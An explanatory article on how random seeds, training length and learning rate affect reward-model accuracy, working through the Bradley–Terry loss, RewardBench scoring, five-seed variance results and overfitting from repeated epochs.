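# How reproducible are reward-model results? Random seeds, training steps and learning rate in preference-model training

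## How a reward model is trained and scored

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person or another language model has picked the better of two answers to the same prompt. The scores then stand in for human judgement. Their best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to give answers that score well. Developers also use them to filter training data and to pick the best of several answers.

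Papers usually report a reward model's quality as a single accuracy figure from one training run, where accuracy is the share of test items on which the model ranks the better answer first. Repeating the training rarely gives exactly the same figure, so if method B beats method A by one point, a reader cannot tell from those two figures whether B is better or just had a luckier run. Judging such a gap requires knowing how the models are trained and scored.

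### Preference pairs and the scalar head

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two public collections. The Tulu preference mix has 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs from existing datasets.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for each one. Normally a final layer turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A reward model replaces that layer with a much smaller one, the scalar head, which multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most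 common design. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the head has about 4,096 weights, while the rest of the model has billions. Those other weights come from earlier training, but the head is new, so its weights start at random values.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

To learn from pairs, training needs a rule that connects two scores to one judgement. The usual rule comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

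$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 100 to every score changes no probability, so a raw score of 5 means nothing by itself, and two reward models trained on the same data can give quite different raw scores while agreeing on every pair.

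The difference that counts is the margin, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{chosen}) - r(x, \text{rejected})\big),$$

with $x$ for the prompt. The formula is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the judge's actual choice.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the prompt "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", giving 1.3 to the chosen answer, "Mercury", and 0.5 to the rejected answer, "Venus". The margin is 0.8, the probability is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, and the loss is 0.37. After some updates, the scores are 2.1 and 0.1, so the margin is 2.0, the probability 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If the original scores were swapped, the margin would be −0.8 and the loss 1.17. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, which is what a reward model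 with no information would get.

The slope of this curve determines how strongly each pair affects the weights during training. At a margin $m$, the slope's magnitude is $1-\sigma(m)$, which is 0.69 at a margin of −0.8, 0.31 at 0.8, and 0.12 at 2.0. Pairs in the wrong order have the strongest effect, but the slope never reaches zero, so training keeps widening margins that are already positive.

### Why loss and accuracy can move apart

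Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin. The Mercury pair counts as correct at a margin of 0.8 or 2.0, though the loss is two thirds lower at 2.0. Over a whole test set, accuracy and loss can rank reward models differently, as three invented reward models scored on the same four pairs show.

| Reward model | Margins on the four pairs | Accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 75% | 0.67 |
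| B | 3, 3, −0.1, −0.1 | 50% | 0.40 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, −5 | 75% | 1.29 |

B has a much lower loss than A but also a lower accuracy. C has the same accuracy as A but nearly twice the loss, all of it from one confident mistake. So a developer who keeps the version with the lowest loss may discard the one with the highest accuracy.

A's accuracy is also less stable than C's. A's margins are all so close to zero that changing a single score by 0.11 could flip a pair and move A's accuracy to 50% or 100%. A change of that size could not flip any of C's pairs. The more test items a reward model decides by a small margin, the more its accuracy will move when training or scoring changes slightly, and the accuracy figure alone does not show how many such items there are.

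### The settings of a training run

At each training step, the software takes a batch of preference pairs, computes the average loss on them, and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. One pass through all the data is an epoch. With batches of 256 pairs, an epoch takes about 1,055 steps on the Tulu mix and about 313 on the Skywork mix, so "one epoch" can mean very different amounts of training. According to Lambert's textbook, the most common practice is to train reward models for one epoch to avoid overfitting (memorizing the training pairs instead of learning what they have in common).

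The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model, calls for smaller updates than the original training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the developers of OLMo 2, an open language model, used a peak rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ for pretraining and $1\times10^{-5}$ for teaching the model to follow instructions. For their reward models, Malik and colleagues tried $1\times10^{-6}$, $3\times10^{-6}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$, a twentyfold range.

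The learning rate usually changes during a run, following a rule called the schedule. A common schedule raises the rate from near zero over a short warmup, then lowers it linearly to zero. With a peak of $3\times10^{-6}$, 50 warmup steps and 1,000 steps in all, the rate is $1.5\times10^{-6}$ at step 25, peaks at step 50, and falls back to $1.5\times10^{-6}$ by step 525. Because the decline is spread over the planned length of the run, a 500-step run with the same peak and warmup has lower rates after step 50 than a 1,000-step run has at the same steps.

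Developers also choose which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-16 LoRA adds two matrices with 131,072 weights in total, under 1% as many. Usually one of the two starts at random values and the other at zero, so the model's behaviour is initially unchanged.

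The base model, data, loss, batch size, learning rate, schedule and number of steps make up the recipe, which the developer fixes before training. The seed, which is not part of the recipe, is the starting number for the computer's random number generator. The generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. The seed determines the initial weights of the head and of any LoRA matrices. It also determines the order of the data, and so which pairs share a batch and which ones arrive while the learning rate is high. If the recipe includes dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, the seed determines which parts. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another, but different seeds lead to different weights and often to different accuracies.

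### Two benchmarks

Researchers used to test a reward model on held-out pairs from the same kind of data as its training set. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* that accuracy on such pairs tops out between 60% and 70% because human annotators disagree so often. The paper's benchmark, RewardBench, uses pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in the rejected code. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and an item counts as correct when the chosen answer scores higher. Random guessing gets 50%.

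RewardBench has four main sections: Chat (358 prompts), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). That makes 2,985 prompts and 5,970 answers, the totals that *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also lists. In Reasoning, 447 math items weigh as much as 984 code items. A fifth section, Prior Sets, gathers about 17,200 pairs from older test sets and counts half as much as each of the others in the final score:

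$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}.$$

A reward model's final score depends on which sections are averaged. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the leader in the 2024 paper, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the four main sections and 74.3 on Prior Sets, for a final score of 89.0. Averaging only the main sections would give 90.8. The 1.8-point difference comes entirely from the averaging, yet it is as large as many gains that papers report as progress.

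RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is harder than the first version, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it. About 70% of its prompts are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In five of its six categories, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest, so random guessing gets 25%.

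A reward model gets an item of this kind right only if all three margins are positive. A model that gets 90% of the individual comparisons right could get anywhere from 70% to 90% of the items right, depending on whether its mistakes are spread across different prompts or concentrated on the same ones. Accuracies on the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

| Category | Prompts | What marks the right answer | Points of overall score per prompt |
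|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | 0.035 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | It meets a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 0.104 |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the correct result | 0.091 |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a rubric requires | 0.037 |
| Focus | 495 | It addresses the question in the prompt | 0.034 |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers are right | Not plain accuracy |

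Ties is scored differently, because the size of the margins counts as well as their sign. For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct answer should score above every incorrect one, and the gap between the correct and incorrect answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. Suppose "red" scores 2.0, "green" 1.4 and "brown" 1.1. The reward model meets only the first condition, because the gap of 0.3 between "green" and "brown" is smaller than the 0.6 between "red" and "green".

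The overall score is the plain average of the six category scores, regardless of how many prompts each category has. One prompt in Precise Instruction Following therefore moves the total three times as far as one in Focus, as the last column of the table shows. Precise Instruction Following, Math and Ties together contain less than a quarter of the prompts (445 of 1,865) but make up half the score. The leading reward model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 84.1 overall. Weighting the categories by their number of prompts would raise that to 88.7, because the model does best on two of the large categories (98.4 on Focus, 96.7 on Safety) and worst on the smallest of the five that use plain accuracy (66.3 on Precise Instruction Following).

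### Four things that can move a published score

Suppose a paper reports a score of 70.0 on RewardBench 2, and a second team that follows the paper gets 68.8. Even if both teams average the categories in the same way, the 1.2-point gap has four possible sources.

Two teams may use different training recipes. The three learning rates that Malik and colleagues tried, combined with one, two or three epochs, make nine recipes for a single base model and dataset. If a paper states all its settings, readers can treat a difference in recipe as an informative difference in method. But if it omits a setting such as the warmup length, the second team has to guess, and the effect of a wrong guess looks to them like random variation.

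Two runs of the same recipe can use different seeds. The spread of accuracy between runs of one recipe is the training variance, which researchers usually express as a standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical distance of a run from the average. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on collecting preference data cheaply, reports an SD of about 1.1 percentage points on RewardBench 2 over five seeds. Runs with the same seed can also differ, because parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The paper therefore also tests five runs that all use seed 42.

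The choice of test items is a third source of variation. The 160 prompts in Precise Instruction Following are a small sample of those it could have contained, and another 160 would have given a different accuracy. This item-sampling error limits what a score can show about prompts outside the benchmark, but it cannot explain why two teams get different results on the same 1,865 prompts. Teams may also test on different prompts. For instance, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties, sets aside 100 prompts from each remaining category for developing its method, and tests on the other 1,263.

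Finally, the scoring software can change a reward model's measured accuracy even when the model's weights are fixed. This scoring noise arises when the evaluation code uses a different batch size, lower numerical precision, or different formatting markers around the prompt and answer. Tiny numerical differences flip only items with margins near zero, while wrong formatting can affect every score.

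To measure one of these sources, a team has to hold the other three constant. Measuring training variance requires training the whole reward model several times. Measuring scoring noise takes far less compute because the team can score the same saved weights repeatedly. Malik and colleagues, who worked mainly on Nvidia H100 processors, report that one pass over RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes for a typical reward model with 8 billion weights.

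## Random seeds: what they change and how far accuracy moves

Repeating a training run takes a lot of compute. Malik and colleagues needed 64 GPU-hours per epoch for a reward model with 8 billion weights and 1,280 for one with 70 billion. Training the larger model with five seeds would take 6,400 GPU-hours per epoch and yield no new method, which probably explains why papers so often report a single run. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, however, gives five-seed results for every category of RewardBench 2 in an appendix.

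### What a seed changes

Of the random choices that a seed controls, the head's initial weights matter from the first step. Write $h$ for the last token's hidden state and $w$ for the head's weights, so that the score is $r = w \cdot h$. For a pair with margin $m$, the slopes of the loss with respect to the two hidden states are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{\text{chosen}}} = -(1-\sigma(m))\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{\text{rejected}}} = (1-\sigma(m))\,w.$$

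Training therefore shifts the chosen answer's hidden state along $w$ and the rejected answer's hidden state the opposite way. The direction of the shift is random at first because $w$ starts out random. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016), so two runs with different seeds begin by shifting the same hidden states in unrelated directions.

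LoRA adds randomness inside the model. Let $W$ be a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and $G$ the slope of the loss with respect to it. In full fine-tuning, one step of plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ changes $W$ by $-\eta G$. LoRA instead adds a product $BA$, where at rank 64 the random matrix $A$ has 64 rows and $B$ starts at zero. The slope with respect to $B$ is $GA^{\top}$, so after one step $B = -\eta G A^{\top}$, and the layer has changed by

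$$\Delta W = BA = -\eta\, G A^{\top} A,$$

leaving out a constant scaling factor. Multiplying by $A^{\top}A$ discards everything except 64 of the 4,096 directions in the layer's input, and the seed picks those 64. The restriction loosens once $A$ starts to change too, from the second step on. Full fine-tuning has no such restriction, so there the seed acts only through the head, the data order and any dropout.

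*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) suggests that GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, adds variation beyond data shuffling and LoRA initialisation because the model samples its own answers during training. Reward-model training doesn't have this extra randomness because it uses a fixed set of answers.

### How a small difference grows

Data order matters because the effect of a pair depends on what the model has already learned. Suppose many training pairs have a chosen answer that is both longer and more accurate than the rejected one. In one run, the first batches happen to favour longer answers, and the margin on these pairs soon reaches 2.0. The slope of the loss is then only 0.12, so the pairs hardly change the weights and the model learns little from them about accuracy. In another run, the margin on the same pairs is still zero and the slope is 0.5, so the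 model can learn more from them about accuracy. Both runs may fit the training pairs equally well, but they will disagree on test items where the longer answer is wrong, and probably on many of those items at once.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which studied pretraining rather than reward models, trained five language models with 300 million weights under each of three conditions. The standard deviation (SD) of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights differed, 0.0072 when only the data order differed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources were independent and their variances simply added, the SD would have been 0.0105 when both differed. The lower figure fits the idea that either source alone is enough to make runs diverge, though SDs from five runs are too rough to rule out simple addition.

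Researchers had the same problem earlier with BERT, a language model from 2018. Jesse Dodge and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned it hundreds of times per task and found that the initial weights of the new output layer and the data order contributed about equally to the variance. Marius Mosbach and colleagues (2020) traced many failed BERT runs to gradients that vanished early in training.

If any difference between runs, however small, were enough to cause the variation seen across seeds, then runs with the same seed, which differ only in how the hardware rounds numbers, would vary as much as runs with different seeds. The appendix to *ActiveUltraFeedback* lets us check this for reward models.

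### Five seeds, and one seed five times

The base model was Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open chat model with 8 billion weights. The researchers trained it for two epochs using LoRA with rank 64 and dropout of 0.1, batches of 128 pairs, and a constant learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. Two epochs on UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 61,000 preference pairs, take roughly 950 steps. They ran this recipe with five different seeds, then five more times with seed 42. The base model scores 29.0 on RewardBench 2, and the table gives the gain over that score in percentage points.

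| Category | Mean gain, five seeds | SD, five seeds | Mean gain, seed 42 five times | SD, seed 42 five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 34.4 | 1.9 | 36.3 | 0.5 |
| Focus | 49.5 | 2.9 | 44.4 | 0.6 |
| Math | 14.5 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 0.7 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 9.5 | 3.1 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| Safety | 45.3 | 3.6 | 54.6 | 0.6 |
| Ties | 25.3 | 7.2 | 25.2 | 0.8 |
| Overall | 29.8 | 1.1 | 29.2 | 0.4 |

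In every category, the SD with a fixed seed is at most about a quarter of the SD with different seeds. Evidently, 950 steps were too few for rounding differences to grow to full size. These differences also contribute to the five-seed spread, since those runs used the same kind of hardware. But variances subtract, so perfectly repeatable hardware would lower the overall SD only from 1.1 to about $\sqrt{1.1^2-0.4^2}$, or 1.0.

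The variances of two groups of five runs could still differ by chance. In an F-test with groups of this size, the ratio of the variances must exceed 9.6 to be significant at the 5% level. The ratios for all six categories exceed this threshold, ranging from 14 to 81, while the ratio for the overall score, 7.6, falls just short.

Changing the seed had no measurable effect when the same team trained chatbots with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The average score over four benchmarks had an SD of 0.3 points across five seeds and 0.4 across five runs with seed 42. It is unclear whether the reward models' greater sensitivity comes from their randomly initialized head. DPO keeps the language model's own output layer, but so do SimPO and IPO, two related methods that had five-seed SDs of 1.5 and 1.1. The chatbot benchmarks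 also differ from the reward-model ones because they require generating text. Retraining reward models with only the head reseeded would show how much the head contributes.

### Why some categories move so much

Ties has by far the largest SD, at 7.2 points. The paper attributes this to a reward model's ability to detect subtle differences depending heavily on its random starting point. The scoring rule probably also contributes, because it counts the size of the gaps between scores, and a single misplaced answer can ruin the result for a prompt when there are only 102 prompts. Ties makes up a sixth of the overall score, so its SD alone would move that score by 1.2 points.

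Safety's SD of 3.6 points, or about 16 of its 450 prompts, is also larger than independent changes on individual prompts could explain. If the result on every prompt were an independent coin toss in each run, the SD would be $0.5/\sqrt{450}$, or only 2.4 points, and results on most prompts surely vary less than a coin toss. Focus, with an SD of 2.9 points, also exceeds its coin-toss limit of 2.2. The most likely explanation is that changing the seed flips the results for whole groups of prompts together. In Safety, where the right answer is sometimes a refusal and sometimes not, one run may score refusals slightly higher than another.

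Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found a clear case of such a shift outside reward modelling. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, they fine-tuned chatbots to reason in Greek and tested them on logic problems with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". Changing one model's seed cut its success rate on the "true" problems from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its success rates on the other two classes stayed the same. The drop came from the model answering "unknown" where it had answered "true" with the first seed, rather than from a loss of logical ability.

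These shifts can cancel out in an average. If the six RewardBench 2 categories varied independently, their SDs would imply an overall SD of 1.6, but the team measured 1.1. Runs that did well in one category may have tended to do worse in another, though a gap this size could easily be chance. Either way, the overall score can stay stable while category scores change a lot, so a claim about a single category needs that category's own SD.

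### When the seed also affects the training data

*ActiveUltraFeedback* is mainly about choosing which answers to compare. For each prompt, 30 language models write candidate answers, and a small auxiliary reward model helps select two for a judge to compare. The researchers repeated this selection with five seeds, keeping the candidate answers and the judge's scores fixed, and trained a reward model on each resulting dataset.

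The paper compares two selection rules. DeltaUCB always picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in quality, while DRTS draws plausible scores at random and picks the best and worst answers under those draws. The reward models gained 28.2 points with DeltaUCB (SD 1.1) and 27.7 with DRTS (SD 2.5). According to the paper, the larger SD is expected because DRTS involves sampling. That makes sense, but the ratio of the variances is 5.2, well below the 9.6 needed for statistical significance, so these runs do not establish that DRTS varies more.

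The averages are more surprising than the SDs. In its main comparison on UltraFeedback prompts, the paper reports one gain per method.

| Training pairs | Reported gain | Five-seed mean and SD |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 27.8 | not tested |
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 29.5 | 29.8 ± 1.1 |
| DRTS | 31.2 | 27.7 ± 2.5 |
| DeltaUCB | 33.9 | 28.2 ± 1.1 |

The reported gain for the original pairs agrees with the five-seed mean, but the one for DeltaUCB is 5.2 SDs above its mean, and seed variation is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The stability runs may have used different prompts or different settings for the selection step, which the researchers tuned separately for reward models and for chatbots. If the set-ups were the same, however, the new methods have no lead over random choice on RewardBench 2, because their five-seed means are about the same as its single result.

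The paper's chatbot results are much more robust to the choice of seed. Averaged across the four benchmarks, DPO on randomly chosen pairs gained 4.6 points, while DRTS gained a mean of 11.4 points over five seeds and DeltaUCB 10.1, each with an SD of 0.6.

### Two problems in the fixed-seed table

The overall score weights the six categories equally, so its mean over five runs should equal the average of the six category means. It does for the five-seed runs but not for the seed-42 runs, where the category gains average 31.3 and the paper reports an overall gain of 29.2. Rounding cannot explain the 2.1-point difference, so at least one of the printed figures is wrong or comes from other runs.

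Safety is a problem too. Its mean gain with seed 42 is 54.6, which is 2.6 SDs above the five-seed mean of 45.3. No member of a group of five can lie that far from the group's own mean. If one value is $d$ above the mean, the other four must together be $d$ below it, and they add least to the variance when each is $d/4$ below. The variance is then at least

$$\frac{d^2 + 4(d/4)^2}{4} = 0.3125\,d^2,$$

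which makes the SD at least $0.559\,d$. So $d$ can be at most 1.79 SDs. A run with seed 42 in the five-seed group could have gained at most 51.7 points on Safety. By the same rule, even the lowest of the five seed-42 runs gained about 53.5.

So either seed 42 was not among the five seeds, something else about the set-up changed, or the figure is a misprint. The simplest possibility is that seed 42 was a sixth seed. A new run would land this far from the mean of five others about 8% of the time, which is unremarkable across six categories. A misprint of 54.6 for 45.6 would explain the Safety discrepancy, but the categories would then average 29.8, which still does not match the printed 29.2.

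None of this changes the main finding that fixing the seed reduces the spread, because the reduction appears in each of the six categories. The overall SD of 0.4 is less reliable because it comes from the row with inconsistent figures.

### How much five runs can show

The SD of 1.1 is a rough estimate because it comes from only five runs. If scores are normally distributed, the chi-squared distribution gives the range of true SDs compatible with a measured SD.

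| Number of runs | 95% interval, as a multiple of the measured SD | Interval for a measured SD of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 0.5 to 35 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.6 to 6.9 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.7 to 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.8 to 1.6 |

The intervals extend further above the measured SD than below it. A few runs can easily have similar accuracies by chance, so a small measured SD is weak evidence that a recipe is stable. With three runs, the true SD could be six times the measured one.

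If the true SD is 1.1 points, the difference between two single runs of the recipe has an SD of $\sqrt{2}\times1.1$, or 1.6 points. The average gap between two such runs is then 1.2 points, the same as the gap between the two teams in the earlier example, and 95% of gaps are below $1.96\times\sqrt{2}\times1.1$, or about 3 points. But the SD is itself estimated from only five runs. To allow for that uncertainty, we replace 1.96 with 2.78, the t-distribution value for five runs, which raises the limit to 4.3 points.

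The assumption that scores follow a bell curve may also be wrong. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one Greek recipe with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The SD is 4.4, but the runs look more like two normal results and one failure than like draws from a bell curve. If a recipe occasionally fails, five runs may include no failures, and the measured SD will then be far too low.

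### Evidence from other reward models

Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models with 8 billion weights. Their list of 17 reward models used for reinforcement learning contains two pairs whose members share the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs. One pair scores 60.0 and 59.1 on RewardBench 2, and the other scores 72.9 and 71.9. Malik and colleagues mention variation across seeds but do not say that the seed was the only difference within these pairs. If it was, the gaps would imply SDs of 0.6 and 0.7, which are compatible with 1.1 because each comes from only two runs. In both pairs, the model that scores lower on RewardBench 2 scores higher on another benchmark, RM-Bench (67.3 against 66.9, and 71.2 against 70.1).

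*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also retrained reward models, comparing a training method called CROME with two alternatives. The researchers trained reward models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT three times per method and plotted the SDs as error bars. They describe the bars as relatively small and the improvements as typically several SDs wide. The second statement is weaker evidence than it seems, because three runs give only a rough estimate of an SD.

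To isolate the effect of the head, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, froze a Gemma-2B-IT model and trained ten heads on it, each with 2,048 weights. Because the heads trained together on a summed loss, they all received the same pairs in the same order, and only their initial weights differed. On RewardBench, the ten scores for the same chosen answer had an average variance above 4, or an SD of about 2. The margins also varied substantially, so the heads' scores differed by more than a constant offset.

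The paper attributes this disagreement to limited data and the randomness of training. The heads may also have trained too briefly to move far from their initial weights. The optimiser, AdamW, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. With a peak rate of $1\times10^{-5}$, a declining schedule and 2,060 steps, a weight could move about 0.01 in total. Common software defaults give the weights of such a head an initial SD between 0.013 and 0.02, so much of the initial randomness could have remained. The effect on accuracy depends on the size of the margins. If a pair's margin has an SD of 2 across heads, about 16% of heads rank the pair in the wrong order when its average margin is 2, but only 0.1% do when it is 6.

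Some papers report variation across seeds without retraining. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that compute scores by random sampling. Scoring with ten seeds gave SDs of 0.18 and 0.10 points for two fixed models, which indicates how repeatable the scoring is but not how much results would vary between training runs. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) averages benchmark scores for image reward models over five inference seeds. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), the seed determines which preference data a language model uses to write its judging criteria, and scores on RewardBench 2 had an SD of 0.35 across five runs.

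| Work | What differed between runs | Runs | Spread | Covers retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Training seed, 8B model with LoRA | 5 | SD 1.1 | Yes |
| Malik and colleagues | Probably the training seed, 8B models | 2 pairs | Gaps of 0.9 and 1.0 | Probably |
| *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* | Training run, 9B model | 3 | Error bars in a plot | Yes |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Initial weights of the head, frozen 2B model | 10 | Score SD of about 2 (not accuracy) | Head only |
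| *Diffusion Reward Models* | Scoring seed | 10 | SD 0.10 and 0.18 | No |
| *Joint Reward Modeling* | Scoring seed | 5 | Average only | No |
| *Auto-Rubric* | Data for writing criteria | 5 | SD 0.35 | No |

It is hard to tell how many other teams have published results from repeated training runs. Only the first row of the table gives an SD of accuracy from more than two runs, and it covers one base model, one dataset and one LoRA recipe. The SD may differ for larger reward models and for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning removes the random initialization of the LoRA matrices, but it also lets billions more weights diverge between runs.

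## Training steps and epochs: when more training helps and when it overfits

If a paper fully describes the length of training, a second team can copy it, unlike a lucky seed. Papers usually give the length in epochs, which alone do not determine the number of weight updates. Developers also disagree about whether a second pass over the data helps or harms a reward model.

### From epochs to steps

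The number of steps in an epoch is the number of training pairs divided by the batch size. With 80,000 pairs and batches of 128, an epoch has 625 steps. Cutting the batch size to 16 raises this to 5,000, although the model trains on the same pairs.

Published recipes vary even more than this. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott et al., 2024) used about 5,000 pairs in batches of 32, so its single epoch had 155 steps. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding et al., 2024) used up to 400,000 pairs in batches of 16. One epoch on that full set takes about 25,000 steps, or 160 times as many.

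With a fixed number of epochs, a larger dataset also means more training steps. Yang and colleagues trained on 40,000 pairs and on 400,000 pairs, for two epochs each time. Their standard reward model based on Mistral-7B scored 68.2 on RewardBench with the smaller set and 76.3 with the larger one. However, the model trained on the larger set also received ten times as many updates (about 50,000 instead of 5,000), so some of the gain may come from longer training. A 5,000-step run on the larger set would help to separate the two effects.

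Sometimes a reader cannot work out the step count even when a paper gives the data size, the epochs and the batch size. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used batches of two pairs, added up the gradients from two batches before each update, and ran each experiment on two GPUs. An epoch on their 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs takes 12,500 steps if the batch size is per GPU and 25,000 if it is the total across both GPUs. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, gives a batch size of 1,024, but each training sample packs several pairs together. One epoch on its 4 million samples takes about 3,900 steps if the batch size counts pairs, and fewer if it counts packs.

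### Why repeated pairs cause overfitting

During the first epoch, every pair is new to the reward model, so it can only improve on upcoming pairs by learning patterns that hold across many of them. From the second epoch on, the model trains on pairs it has already seen, so it can also lower the loss by memorizing them.

The slope of the loss never reaches zero, so each further pass widens even a margin of 2.0, where the slope is 0.12. The slope is much larger for mislabelled pairs. If the model scores the better answer 2.0 higher but the other answer is labelled as preferred, the margin is −2.0 and the slope is 0.88. If a tenth of the training pairs are mislabelled this way and the rest have a margin of 2.0, the mislabelled pairs account for about 45% of the total slope. The general patterns in the data contradict these labels, so the model can fit them only through details peculiar to each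 pair, such as an unusual phrase.

Very wide margins raise the loss on new data even when the label is right. Suppose three quarters of people prefer answer A to answer B. The margin that best predicts the next person's choice is $\log(0.75/0.25)$, or 1.1, and the expected loss there is 0.56. But preference datasets often hold only one judgement per pair, and a larger margin always fits a single judgement in favour of A better. If training widens the margin to 3.0, the expected loss on new judgements is 0.80, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model with no information, and at 5.0 it is 1.26. The accuracy is 75% at all of these margins, because A always scores higher.

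Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, analysed this effect in a simplified setting where each answer has its own separate score. In their example, three answers have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between the first and second answers, but only one between the first and third. The third answer has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it does, its fitted score is infinitely far above the first answer's. If the first answer wins, the margin is infinite in the other direction, so in either case the fitted scores predict the winner with complete certainty from a single judgement.

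With unlimited data on every comparison, the fitted scores converge to the true ones, but comparisons that remain rare can cause large errors. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-answer case in which the loss on new data becomes arbitrarily large with a probability of at least 9%. In their construction, the rare comparison appears exactly once about 37% of the time, and the worse answer wins in 27% of those cases, so the probability of both is about 10%.

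The same analysis shows why stopping early helps. If all answers start with equal scores, after one gradient step each answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, the first answer would win about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second. Even if it lost its single comparison with the third, its net total would be 461, against 1 for the third answer and −462 for the second. The best answer still ranks first because one comparison can change the totals only slightly.

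This theorem supports short training in general, but not one epoch in particular. Its gradient step uses the whole dataset at once, while an epoch usually has hundreds or thousands of steps. Real reward models also share weights across all answers, so they can score an answer that is rare in the training data by its resemblance to others.

Zhu and colleagues therefore also trained real reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights, on comparisons that a larger reward model had relabelled. With ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one to two epochs. The researchers then tried replacing each label after every epoch with a mixture of 30% old label and 70% the model's predicted probability. For a pair with a margin of 0.8, the label drops from 1 to 0.78, and the best-fitting margin drops from infinity to 1.3. For a pair with a margin of −2.0, the new label is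 0.38, which makes the other answer the more likely winner. With these softer labels, the loss kept falling until it levelled off, which is good evidence that the hard labels had caused the loss to rise earlier.

### InstructGPT and the one-epoch rule

The usual source for training reward models for one epoch is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a single reward model with 6 billion weights to train all the final InstructGPT models. It trained this reward model for one epoch on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. With 64 prompts per batch, that took about 516 steps. The learning rate started at $9\times10^{-6}$ and fell to 10% of that value along a cosine curve.

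An appendix reports that changing the learning rate by up to 50% in either direction led to similar performance. But training for several epochs quickly overfitted the model and clearly worsened the validation loss (the loss on held-out data). The paper does not report how much the loss rose or whether accuracy also fell.

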